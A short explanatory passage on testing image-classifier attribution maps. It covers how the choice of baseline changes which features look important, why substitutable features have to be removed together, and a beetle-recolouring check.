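The full table shows that the model depends on both the centre and the surround. A black baseline alone would make the centre look unimportant, and a white baseline alone would make the surround look unimportant.

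A test has to replace features together if they can substitute for each other. If the output is the larger of a and b, and both are 1, setting only one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. For the black beetle, a user would recolour the entire body in several colours, then recolour a background patch of the same size in the same colours. If the score for "beetle" falls much further when the body changes, the network probably relies on the black body, even if the map gives it little credit.
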